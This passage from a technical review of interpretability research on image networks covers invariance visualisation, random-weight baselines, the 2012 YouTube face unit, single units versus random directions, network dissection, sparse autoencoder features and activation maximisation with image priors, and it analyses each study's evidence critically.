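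p(x) = √((w₁ᵀx)² + (w₂ᵀx)² + … + (wₘᵀx)²)

where w₁ to wₘ are the weight pictures of the detectors it combines. Training uses no labels. It makes the pooling outputs as small as possible on average, while keeping detectors that look at the same patch at right angles to one another, so that they don't all learn the same thing.

To find out which changes to the input these units tolerated, the group extended Berkes and Wiskott's calculation for quadratic units to units of any kind. Stanford's *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* describes the procedure, which ranks the directions around the best input x₊ as for a quadratic unit, except that H is now the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), computed numerically at x₊. Each entry of H is the rate at which the slope for one pixel changes as another pixel gets brighter. H is the same everywhere for a quadratic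 unit, but for other units it describes only the immediate surroundings of x₊. As before, moving away from x₊ in one of these directions produces a short film.

Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* shows the results for a network with one layer of pooling units, trained on small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. The best input for one unit, which covers 10 by 10 pixels, is a Gabor-like pattern. In the films for the unit's five flattest directions, the pattern shifts, rotates or changes size. The unit's response falls fastest when the pattern's two edges turn in opposite directions and stop being parallel. The films for most other trained units are similar.

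These films support the claim that the tiled network learned more than tolerance to shifts. But the network was an easy test for the extended method. Each pooling unit computes the square root of a quadratic function, and taking the root preserves order. The unit therefore has the same best input and ranking of directions as the quadratic function, so Berkes and Wiskott's exact method would have found them too.

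The formula also suggests that the fastest-falling direction shown in the film may be an arbitrary choice among many. In the classification experiments of Le and colleagues, each pooling unit combined a 3 by 3 block of detectors. Each detector covered 8 by 8 pixels, so the block covered 10 by 10. If the displayed unit had the same layout, its input had 100 dimensions and fed only nine detectors. At least 91 independent directions would then produce no response in any of the detectors, and the unit's response would fall equally fast along all of them.

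A classification test gave separate evidence that the network's features tolerate changes in viewing angle and lighting. Le and colleagues trained a classifier on 675 labelled photographs of toys, taken from a few angles in a few kinds of lighting. They then tested it on the full test set, which included all the other angles and lighting conditions. Its accuracy was 72.2% with the tiled network's features and 20.8% with raw pixels, which is about chance for five categories. The features help, but the result doesn't show that the tiling is responsible, because Le and colleagues didn't report how an ordinary convolutional network performed on this test.

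### The same films for random weights

The group also made films for units with random weights. Some of these units had best inputs that looked like gratings, so anyone who looked only at those inputs could have mistaken the units for trained ones. But their flattest directions were often messy and did not correspond to a clean shift, rotation or change of size.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, explained where the gratings come from. They analysed a pooling unit that applies one filter at every position in a patch, squares the results and adds them up. Any patch is a sum of waves with different widths and orientations, and so is any filter. If wave ω has strength X(ω) in the patch and F(ω) in the filter, the unit's output is proportional to

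Σ F(ω)² X(ω)²

The patch has a fixed norm, so the X(ω)² add up to a fixed total, and the output is highest when that total is all in the filter's strongest wave. Suppose three waves have squared strengths of 5, 4.9 and 4 in a random filter. A patch made only of the first wave scores 5, while an equal mixture of all three scores about 4.6. The best input is therefore a clean grating, even though the filter looks like noise. If the filter's strongest component is uniform brightness, the best input is a blank patch instead. Shifting the grating changes only the wave's phase, which does not appear in the formula, so the unit's output stays the same under any shift, even without training.

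The proof assumes that the filter wraps around from one edge of the patch to the other. For a filter that doesn't wrap around, Saxe and colleagues proved that some grating comes within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the highest possible output, where k is the width of the filter f and n is the width of the patch. This guarantee is useful only when the patch is much larger than the filter. With k = 8 and n = 10, it allows a gap of about 205‖f‖², although the output of nine detectors can't exceed 9‖f‖².

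The proof also assumes the same filter at every position, but neighbouring filters in a tiled network can differ. That may be why the random units in the films did not tolerate shifts as cleanly as the formula predicts.

Random networks could also classify well. On the toy photographs, Saxe and colleagues reached 95.2% with random filters in a convolutional version of Le's best design, against 96.1% for the trained tiled network. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where the best trained design they tried reached 59.5% and the best random one reached 53.2%. So neither a tidy best input nor a good score on the toy photographs is good evidence of learning. The invariance films separated trained from random units better, but people judged them by eye, and the group published only a few, without a statistical test like Berkes and Wiskott's.

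### Where the second derivatives fail

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) objects to the whole approach, describing the invariances of higher layers as extremely complex and a quadratic approximation around the best input as too simple to capture them.

The calculation has a more basic problem in networks built from rectifiers and weighted sums. A unit's response in these networks consists of linear pieces joined at creases, and within each piece every second derivative is zero. The response therefore falls equally fast in all directions on the sphere, so the calculation can't rank them. A researcher could measure the response over larger steps that cross the creases, but the ranking would then depend on the step size.

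The films also follow a great circle, so every frame is a mixture of the same two pictures in different proportions. This is enough to show the shifting stripes that a complex cell responds to. But if a short edge moves across the patch by several times its own width, mixing two pictures can't produce all the positions in between. The inputs the unit accepts then lie on a curved surface, and a great circle soon leaves it.

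Erhan worked on this problem as a doctoral student. In a talk at Microsoft, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan presented tools for visualising the "invariance manifold" of units in upper layers. (A manifold is a curve or surface, possibly with many dimensions.) Erhan called the manifolds interpretable and used them to compare networks trained in different ways on unlabelled data. Erhan described the work as in progress and the comparison as qualitative, so the talk supports the idea of following a unit's invariances away from the peak more than any particular finding about them.

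### Starting the search from clusters of photographs

A method that stays near one peak in a unit's activation will miss a second one elsewhere. The unit for "grocery store" in an image classifier has to respond both to shelves of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park, and no small change to one image produces the other. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called these different kinds of input the facets of a unit. They looked for them in a close relative of AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories.

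For a unit that stands for a category, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the category through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the next-to-last layer for each.
2. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
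4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximisation from each of these blurry averages instead of from noise.

The search also smooths the picture to keep it recognisable. For the bell pepper unit, the results included a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For the cinema unit, some starting points led to rows of seats and a stage, and others led to the outside of the building by day or by night.

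A picture could strongly activate one category and still be classified as another. The network's top labels for two of the grocery store pictures were custard apple and fig, with grocery store second. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that many training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit, so these labels probably reflect the training data.

Hidden units have no category, so for each one they clustered the 1,000 photographs (out of 50,000) that activated it most. In the first two layers, the different starts gave no noticeably different pictures. From the third layer on, the pictures differed, first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object.

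Layers six and seven did not follow this pattern. The photographs that most activated one unit in layer six included turtles, divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but the search ended at something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from faces or cars. When Nguyen and colleagues used another method to trace which pixels had activated the unit, it highlighted circular shapes resembling goggles. They concluded that the unit may combine several concepts, with the goggled turtle as the main one. So even when a unit responds to very different photographs, the search can produce the same picture from every starting image, much as it did for the simulated complex cell.

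The result of a search depends heavily on the starting image. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two photographs from different clusters, the search usually ended at one kind of picture or the other, not at a mixture. But when they started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it drifted to a whole pepper. They could not tell whether the unit ignores stuffing or whether more searches end at whole peppers because whole peppers are more common. So a missing facet is not evidence that the unit rejects that kind of input.

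The number of pictures is little evidence of how many facets a unit has. The researcher chooses how many groups to cluster the photographs into, so a unit with two facets still gets ten pictures if the researcher chooses ten groups. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and described the true number of facets as an open question. The method also can't find an input that the unit accepts if the photographs contain nothing like it.

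### A batch of images that have to differ

Cadena and colleagues made difference part of the search itself. They start with a batch of six images of white noise and change all of them together to maximise

L = Σᵢ y(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term adds up the unit's activations for the images x₁ to x₆. The second term has a small weight, α = 0.0005, and uses P, a separate network's estimate of how probable each image is as a natural picture. The third is the distance d between the two most similar images in the batch, so maximising the objective pushes those two apart. All the images have the same norm.

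With λ = 0, this is ordinary activation maximisation run six times. If λ is too large, the images differ from one another but no longer excite the unit. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, each double the last, and kept the largest that left the average activation above 90% of the maximum. For their simulated complex cell they lowered the threshold to 80%, and the six images showed stripes at evenly spaced positions.

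They chose the smallest distance because the average can be high even when many of the images are identical. Suppose a unit accepts an object of any size between 0 and 1 on some scale. Three images at each end have an average distance of 0.6, while six evenly spaced images manage only 0.47. The smallest distance is 0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so it favours the even spread. (The example that Cadena and colleagues gave, with stripes at different positions in a perfect complex cell, doesn't quite work. Those positions form a circle, on which six evenly spaced images also have the larger average straight-line distance.)

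They applied the method to early layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. In the fifth convolutional layer, all 256 units allowed more variety than units in the same network with random weights, so the network's design alone can't explain the result. The smallest distance grew at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold, before the average activation fell below 90%. The hundredfold figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it is relative to the distance at λ = 0. If two of the six ordinary searches end at almost the same picture, that distance is close to zero, and even a modest spread is a large multiple of it.

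The images fell between two extremes. Cadena and colleagues called units at one extreme texture detectors and units at the other shape detectors. One texture detector responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, whatever the position and orientation of the lines. One shape detector responded only to a round shape in the lower half of its patch, though the shape could vary in size and colour.

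They measured the two kinds of tolerance separately. For texture, they generated a picture twice as wide as the unit's receptive field and optimised it so that crops from anywhere in it would excite the unit. If the crops excite the unit as strongly as the six original images do, its response doesn't depend on position. For shape, they averaged each of the 15 pairs of images pixel by pixel, restored the norm and measured the response again. Averaging two round shapes with slightly different outlines produces another round shape, but it muddles grids set at different angles.

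Units that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other, particularly in the third block of layers. Later layers in that block also tolerated shifts less than earlier ones, which goes against the idea that every kind of invariance grows with depth.

ResNet-50, a newer classifier trained on the same photographs, had almost no texture detectors in its early layers. The images synthesised for its units also varied less at the same 90% threshold. Two networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably in the range of inputs their early units accept, so findings about VGG-19 may not hold for other networks.

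Cadena and colleagues also tried the method on a network that predicts how neurons in a monkey's V1 respond to photographs. They found the familiar simple and complex cells but no other kind of invariance, and concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major kind. Six images per cell from a model of the neurons are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

The 90% threshold also has a weakness, because it applies to the batch average. A batch with five images at full activation and one at 40% would pass. The sixth image would look like an especially interesting invariance, although it activates the unit only weakly.

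### Which differences count

The search can only make the images differ in ways that its distance measures. Cadena and colleagues measured distance by the activations in the convolutional layer just before the unit, because they wanted perceptual differences and not just pixel differences. If that layer discards a difference, such as a small change in brightness, two images that differ only in this way count as identical, so the batch will not show the unit's tolerance to it, even if that tolerance is complete.

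Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, tested how much this choice matters. They began with the best image for a category unit in ResNet-50 and searched for the images farthest from it that still gave the unit a similar activation. The search evolves the 4,096 numbers that an image generator turns into a picture, so it needs no gradient. It also has no λ, and instead keeps the images for which increasing either distance or activation would reduce the other.

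Tausani and colleagues ran this for 77 category units and measured distance in three places: the pixels, a middle layer and a late layer. With pixel distance, the images differed from the original mainly in brightness and contrast. With the middle layer they differed mainly in texture and colour, and with the late layer in viewpoint or in the number of objects. They acknowledge that these labels are rough, but a simple classifier correctly identified which distance had produced an image more than 80% of the time for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, and almost always for the standard version. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

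All three cases used the same target unit, so the differences between the sets come from the choice of distance. A researcher who used only pixel distance might conclude that a cup unit mostly tolerates changes in lighting, while one who used only distance in the late layer might conclude that it mostly tolerates changes in viewpoint.

Researchers must also decide separately how much loss of activation to allow. In the version trained to resist small changes, the images found with pixel distance activated the units an average of 34% less than the originals did. Tausani and colleagues described this as a minor drop, and it was much smaller than that caused by the most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size they tried. The same images would not have met the 90% threshold that Cadena and colleagues used for VGG-19.

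## A face-selective unit learned without labels, and the dispute over single units (Le and colleagues, 2012)

The category units in an image classifier respond to cups or grocery stores because people labelled the training photographs. In 2009, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues looked for such units in networks trained without labels and found none. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) reported that a unit in a much larger network, also trained without labels, responded to faces.

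This network learned from 10 million frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. It is a sparse autoencoder with nine layers in three groups of three. The first layer in each group applies filters to small patches. The second pools neighbouring filters, as in the tiled networks of 2010, and the third evens out local differences in contrast. Filters at different positions do not share weights, which is partly why the network has a billion weights.

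A standard face detector found faces in less than 3% of 100,000 small patches sampled at random from the frames. Lee and colleagues had already obtained face units in 2009, but they used photographs of a single category, which Le and colleagues regarded as a degree of supervision.

### Finding the face unit

Le and colleagues looked for a face unit using 37,000 test images. 13,026 were faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, and the rest were pictures of other things from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, and counted an image as a face if the unit's activation was above the threshold. They kept the most accurate threshold for each unit, then picked the unit with the highest accuracy.

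That unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". It made about 6,800 mistakes, roughly half the 13,026 made by always answering "no face".

Le and colleagues repeated the procedure for human bodies, using black-and-white pictures from a pedestrian benchmark, and for cat faces. They kept the same proportion of positive images, so answering "no" for every image again scores 64.8%.

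| Accuracy (%) | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit, random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best unit with one layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit, no contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Best unit, full network | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

(The paper's text gives 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats.)

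The linear filters are a useful comparison because they involve no learning. Le and colleagues took 100,000 random patches from the training images, measured how closely each test image matched each patch, and kept the patch that separated faces best. This one patch achieved more than half of the face unit's advantage over the constant answer, probably because many of the test faces are similar in size and position. For bodies and cats, the patches gained only about 3 points, while the best units gained about 12 and 10.

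Other methods of learning without labels did worse than the template on faces. Deep autoencoders with three and six layers reached 72.3% and 70.9%, and K-means clustering reached 72.5%. So training on YouTube frames doesn't automatically produce a good face unit.

### The best of many units

Le and colleagues chose the unit and reported its accuracy on the same labelled images. With enough units to choose from, one could look like a face detector by luck.

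The best unit in the network with random weights, selected in the same way from just as many units, reached only 67.0%. The standard error of an accuracy near 65% on 37,000 images is about a quarter of a percentage point, so even the best of a million uninformative units would gain little more than one point by chance. Selection therefore can't account for most of the 17-point gap between the face unit and the constant answer.

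A second worry is that the faces came from one collection and the other pictures from another, so a unit could do well by detecting a difference in framing or photographic style. To test whether the unit depended on training with faces, Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below the best linear filter. A unit that mainly detected photographic style should have lost much less. The test is imperfect because removing faces also removes many pictures of people and their surroundings, but it is good evidence that the network learned about faces from the faces in its training data.

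The unit would still make a poor face detector outside the test. Faces make up 35% of the test images but appeared in less than 3% of random patches from the videos. If the unit is wrong equally often on faces and on other pictures, only about one in eight of the patches it flagged as faces would contain one. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faces.

### The face unit's best inputs and tolerance to change

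Le and colleagues examined the unit's preferences in two ways. First, they looked at the 48 test images that activated it most, all of which were faces. If the unit had no preference, only about 17 of them would be faces, so this is strong evidence that it prefers faces. But the top images can only show preferences for things in the test set.

Le and colleagues also ran activation maximisation, with the norm of the image fixed at 1. (The printed formula has a minimum, but they must have meant the maximum.) The search could have ended at any pattern, and the result looked like a face. They noted that top images may reflect noise and that a search may stop at a local optimum. Since the two methods fail for different reasons, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

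To test invariance, they enlarged, shrank and shifted ten pictures of faces and plotted the unit's average response. They tested rotation in depth with ten sequences of photographs in which a person's head turns to the side. They concluded that the unit was robust to scaling, shifting and rotation in depth. The rotation result is the most interesting, because nothing in the network's design deals with a turning head.

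The test used only ten faces, and averaging their responses can hide failures. If the unit responded fully to seven of the turned heads and not at all to the other three, the average would be 70% of the maximum. Le and colleagues also did not calculate the invariance score from 2009. The test makes it plausible that the unit tolerates these changes for typical faces, but doesn't show how often it fails.

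For the cat and body units, Le and colleagues showed the optimal stimuli and the top test images but no invariance curves. The accuracy tests also provide little evidence of how the categories relate. The cat test compares cat faces with random ImageNet pictures, so a unit that also responded to human faces could still score well.

### Is it a "grandmother neuron"?

"Grandmother neuron" is an informal name for a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person, such as your grandmother. Le and colleagues used it more loosely, for any neuron that is highly specific to a class of things. They suggested that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces by seeing many of them, without rewards or corrections.

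Le and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that a network can learn a face-selective unit without labels. Their network received no labels during training, and such a unit emerged only when the training images included faces. They did, however, need 13,026 labelled faces afterwards to identify the unit.

The experiment doesn't show a grandmother neuron in the strict sense. The unit responds to faces in general, unlike the neurons Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that respond to particular people, and it misclassifies nearly one test image in five.

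It also doesn't show that the network stores its information about faces in this one unit. Hundreds of other units might respond weakly to faces, and a weighted sum of them might separate faces from other images better than the best single unit does. Le and colleagues reported only the best unit's accuracy, so their results can't rule this out.

### Random directions in a layer

A weighted sum of a layer's units corresponds to a direction. If a layer has n units, its activations for a picture x form a list φ(x) of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. For a direction v, with one weight per unit, the response is

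⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Researchers who inspect units one by one assume that these directions are more meaningful than the rest.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their co-authors included Erhan and Goodfellow, who had led the two 2009 studies of single units. In both a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, they picked random directions, found the held-out images with the highest response along each, and compared these with the images that most activated single units.

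In both networks, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a unit. In the digit network, the top images for one unit seemed to share a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction seemed to share a loop at the lower left. Some descriptions of the shared feature needed an "or", for units as well as for directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

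The evidence was a few rows of images, which they judged by eye. They did not count how many units and directions passed, and they did not ask anyone to judge the images without knowing which came from units and which from directions. They also did not try random directions in the YouTube network, which they used only in another part of the paper, on tiny changes to a picture that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

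Top images are also a weak test. Suppose a layer has two units, and sevens produce activations near (10, 0) while ones produce activations near (0, 10). The first unit gives about 10 for sevens and 0 for ones. A direction tilted 40 degrees from that unit's axis toward the other's gives about 7.7 for sevens and 6.4 for ones. If activations vary little within each digit, the top ten images are all sevens in both cases. The unit is a much better detector of sevens, but the difference appears only further down the ranking. If similar pictures have similar activations, the top images for almost any direction will look coherent.

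### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a count. They combined several image collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. People had outlined most of these pixel by pixel. For each unit in a convolutional layer, the method has four steps:

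1. Set a threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all the images.
2. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of each image, and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marks and the concept overlap by the total area that either of them covers. This ratio is the intersection over union.
4. If the highest ratio is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

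A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 3,000 and they share 200, the ratio is 200/3,800, or about 0.053. The unit passes even though four-fifths of the area it marks shows something else. But a strict cut-off could wrongly reject units that detect large objects, because each unit marks only 0.5% of the total area. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

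To test the claim about directions, they randomly rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, replacing its 256 units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units. The drop was smaller when they rotated the axes only part of the way, and it grew as the rotation increased.

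A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. In an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the layers above. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both. The drop therefore doesn't depend on one particular rotation or mean that the network has become worse at its task.

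Zhou and colleagues also found a case that explains how Szegedy and colleagues could have reached the opposite conclusion. One rotated direction seemed to detect heads, and its top images looked highly consistent. But over the whole dataset, it matched heads less well than the best single unit did, much like the 40-degree direction in the made-up layer.

The count misses any unit that detects something Broden has no label for. This could explain the drop only if random directions were much more likely than units to match unlabelled things, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. Bau and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the units in these networks are more meaningful than random directions.

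How meaningful single units are depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (50.5% against about 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. They suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

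Random directions are also easy to beat. In a random direction across 256 units, a typical weight is only about 1/16, so the response mixes small contributions from nearly all the units. A carefully chosen direction might still be better than any single unit.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now think that networks represent more concepts than they have units, an idea called superposition. Suppose a layer has two units. Phones activate only the first, rulers only the second, and parrots both, giving activations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Each unit then responds to two unrelated things, which makes it "polysemantic". But a new unit could add the two activations with weights of 0.71 each, subtract 0.71, and set negative results to zero. It would output about 0.29 for parrots and zero for phones and rulers.

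A sparse autoencoder can learn such combinations. The networks of 2009 used autoencoders to learn from pictures, whereas here the autoencoder's input is the activations φ of a layer in a network that has already finished training. It computes

z = ReLU(W(φ − b)), φ̂ = Vz + b

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error, with a sparsity penalty on z. Each entry of z is a learned feature, with its own direction in the layer. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest few entries.

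Activation maximisation and the invariance score, both from 2009, also work on these features. They require only a number that depends on the image, which a learned feature can supply as easily as a unit can.

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared units and learned features in CLIP, a network that matches photographs with text. They scored each unit or feature by the similarity of the pictures that activate it, as measured with a second network, DINOv2. To compute the score, they rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the similarity over all pairs of pictures, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations.

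The best original unit in each of the five layers tested scored 0.01, while the best learned features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Having more features than units explains only part of this gap. When the autoencoder had as many features as the layer had units, about 90% of the features in CLIP's last layer still scored higher than the original units.

To check the score, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people 1,000 questions. Each question showed the top 16 pictures for each of two units or features and asked which set had pictures that looked more alike and focused on the same thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were almost equal and 93.5% when they were furthest apart.

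The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though. The original units have no ReLU, so after rescaling, an ordinary picture gets a value near the middle of the range. A learned feature is exactly zero for most pictures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show koalas, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. A feature that outputs 1 for koalas and 0 for everything else scores 0.9. A unit whose rescaled activation is 1 for koalas, 0 for one other picture and 0.5 for all the rest scores less than 0.001, even though it has the same top 100 pictures. (This assumes that the score divides by the total weight. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but then a feature that is active for few pictures could not score anywhere near 1.)

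Some of the advantage may therefore come from setting weak responses to zero, which a researcher could also do to an ordinary unit. The questions put to people couldn't reveal this problem, because people saw only the top pictures. The autoencoder also accounted for only 66.8% of the variation in the layer's activations in Pach and colleagues' standard setting, so its features don't describe everything the original units encode.

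### Comparisons with people and labels

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, testing 481 people on units and learned directions from two convolutional classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The units had already passed through a ReLU, so zeroed activations gave neither units nor directions an advantage. Each participant was tested on only units or only learned directions. In each trial, they saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine contrasting pictures, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first group.

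People did better with the learned directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG-16, but only when people judged learned directions, because ResNet-50's units mix more patterns.

Colin and colleagues found these directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, not a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates a layer's activations as sums of a limited number of patterns, using only non-negative numbers. They preferred it because it gives more stable results and because activations after a ReLU can't be negative, whereas a sparse autoencoder can learn directions with negative parts. Their experiments are strong evidence that learned directions can be clearer than units in convolutional classifiers, but only indirect evidence about sparse autoencoders.

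People can also partly predict where features from sparse autoencoders will respond. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested such features in six vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Participants saw a synthetic picture and nine top photographs for a feature, then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a network trained with labels, on a scale where 50 is chance. The experiment did not test single units, so it does not show whether people would predict those less well.

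Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, later calculated Pach and colleagues' score for trained autoencoders, an autoencoder with random weights, and random activations. The average score over all features hardly differed between them. This is not quite a fair test, because Pach and colleagues designed the score for individual features, but they also used it to compare whole sets of features.

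Klotz and colleagues got a clearer result by matching features to human labels for photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. Trained autoencoders matched these labels much better than untrained ones. Klotz and colleagues then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. Features from trained autoencoders often did, while those from untrained autoencoders scored close to zero.

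In one type of autoencoder trained on bird photographs, the match with labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response to edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. Some features in the larger autoencoders probably respond to something that tends to occur with the attribute rather than to the attribute itself.

Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure which set of features is clearest. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the common measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. One was Pach and colleagues' score. In another, a language model describes a feature from captions of image patches, then uses that description to predict how strongly the feature responds to new patches. These two measures did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated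 strongly with how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations or how sparse its features were.

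## Visualising image classifiers (2013 to 2025)

Le and colleagues needed thousands of labelled pictures to find the unit in their network that responded to faces. A classifier trained with labels requires no such search, because its output layer has one unit for each category. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used these output units to apply activation maximisation to a large image classifier. Their network was similar to AlexNet but narrower, and was also trained on ImageNet. Its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of new photographs, a slightly lower error rate than AlexNet's.

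### Pictures of a whole category

For each category, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the picture I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S is the class score, the activation of the category's output unit, and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. λ sets the size of the penalty, which serves the same purpose as the fixed norm in the 2009 search. For a linear unit with weights w, the best picture is w/(2λ). It has the same pattern as before, and λ only determines its contrast.

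Simonyan and colleagues started the search from an image of all zeros. The average training photograph was subtracted from the network's inputs, so this image represented that average. They added the average back at the end.

They maximised the class score and not the probability that the classifier reports. A final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P = exp(S) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

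The sum runs over all categories k, so a search can raise P by lowering the other scores. Suppose a network classifies pictures only as cats or dogs, and a picture scores 2 for each. The probability of "cat" is 0.5. If the search lowers the dog score to −3 and leaves the cat score at 2, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.993, although the picture has not become more like a cat.

Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the class probability and got less distinct pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got the same result in *Feature Visualization* but suggested another possible reason, that optimising through the softmax is harder.

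The class pictures contained recognisable parts of the objects, and often combined several aspects of a category. This showed that the 2009 method could produce understandable pictures from a large classifier, but the parts didn't form a whole object in a plausible scene.

People still make class pictures. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) describes them for networks that classify images of human tissue.

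### High activation without a recognisable picture

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote that an unrestricted search tends to produce images with extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall arrangement.

One reason is the number of pixels. Their network takes colour pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 values. Suppose changing any one value by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, moves a unit's activation by 0.001. Changing every value by 1 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by about 155, and a person would hardly notice the change in the picture. A search that follows the gradient makes these changes.

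Zhu and Cangelosi demonstrated this in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They started the search from a photograph and let each pixel value change by at most 1% of its range for ResNet50V2 and 5% for another network. After 30 steps, a picture that still looked like a ladybird got the label "monarch butterfly". Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. The search raised the butterfly score, as intended, but the resulting picture did not show what a butterfly looks like to the network.

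The fine patterns have two proposed explanations. Olah and colleagues point to layers that skip positions to save computation. If the network applies a three-pixel-wide detector at every second position, every second pixel in a row feeds two copies of the detector and the others feed one. The gradient is then typically larger at the pixels that feed two copies, and following it produces a checkerboard pattern.

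Yosinski and colleagues tentatively proposed an explanation based on the weights. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge detectors for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. The fine detectors may therefore need larger weights to influence a second-layer unit. The gradient passes back to the pixels through the same weights, so it would exaggerate fine detail. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that some of the noise comes from how the search changes the image, not from what the unit detects.

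### Blurring the picture and clearing pixels

The remedy in all the later methods is an image prior, which keeps the search close to pictures that look natural. Yosinski and colleagues used simple operations that clean up the picture after each step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here a is the unit's activation, η is the learning rate, and r is one or more of these operations:

- Multiply every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate.
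- Blur the picture slightly, which removes fine patterns.
- Set the faintest pixels to zero, so that the background stays empty.
- Set to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation.

Yosinski and colleagues estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient. Measuring the contributions exactly would have meant deleting each pixel in turn and rerunning the network, which takes 51,529 runs for one picture.

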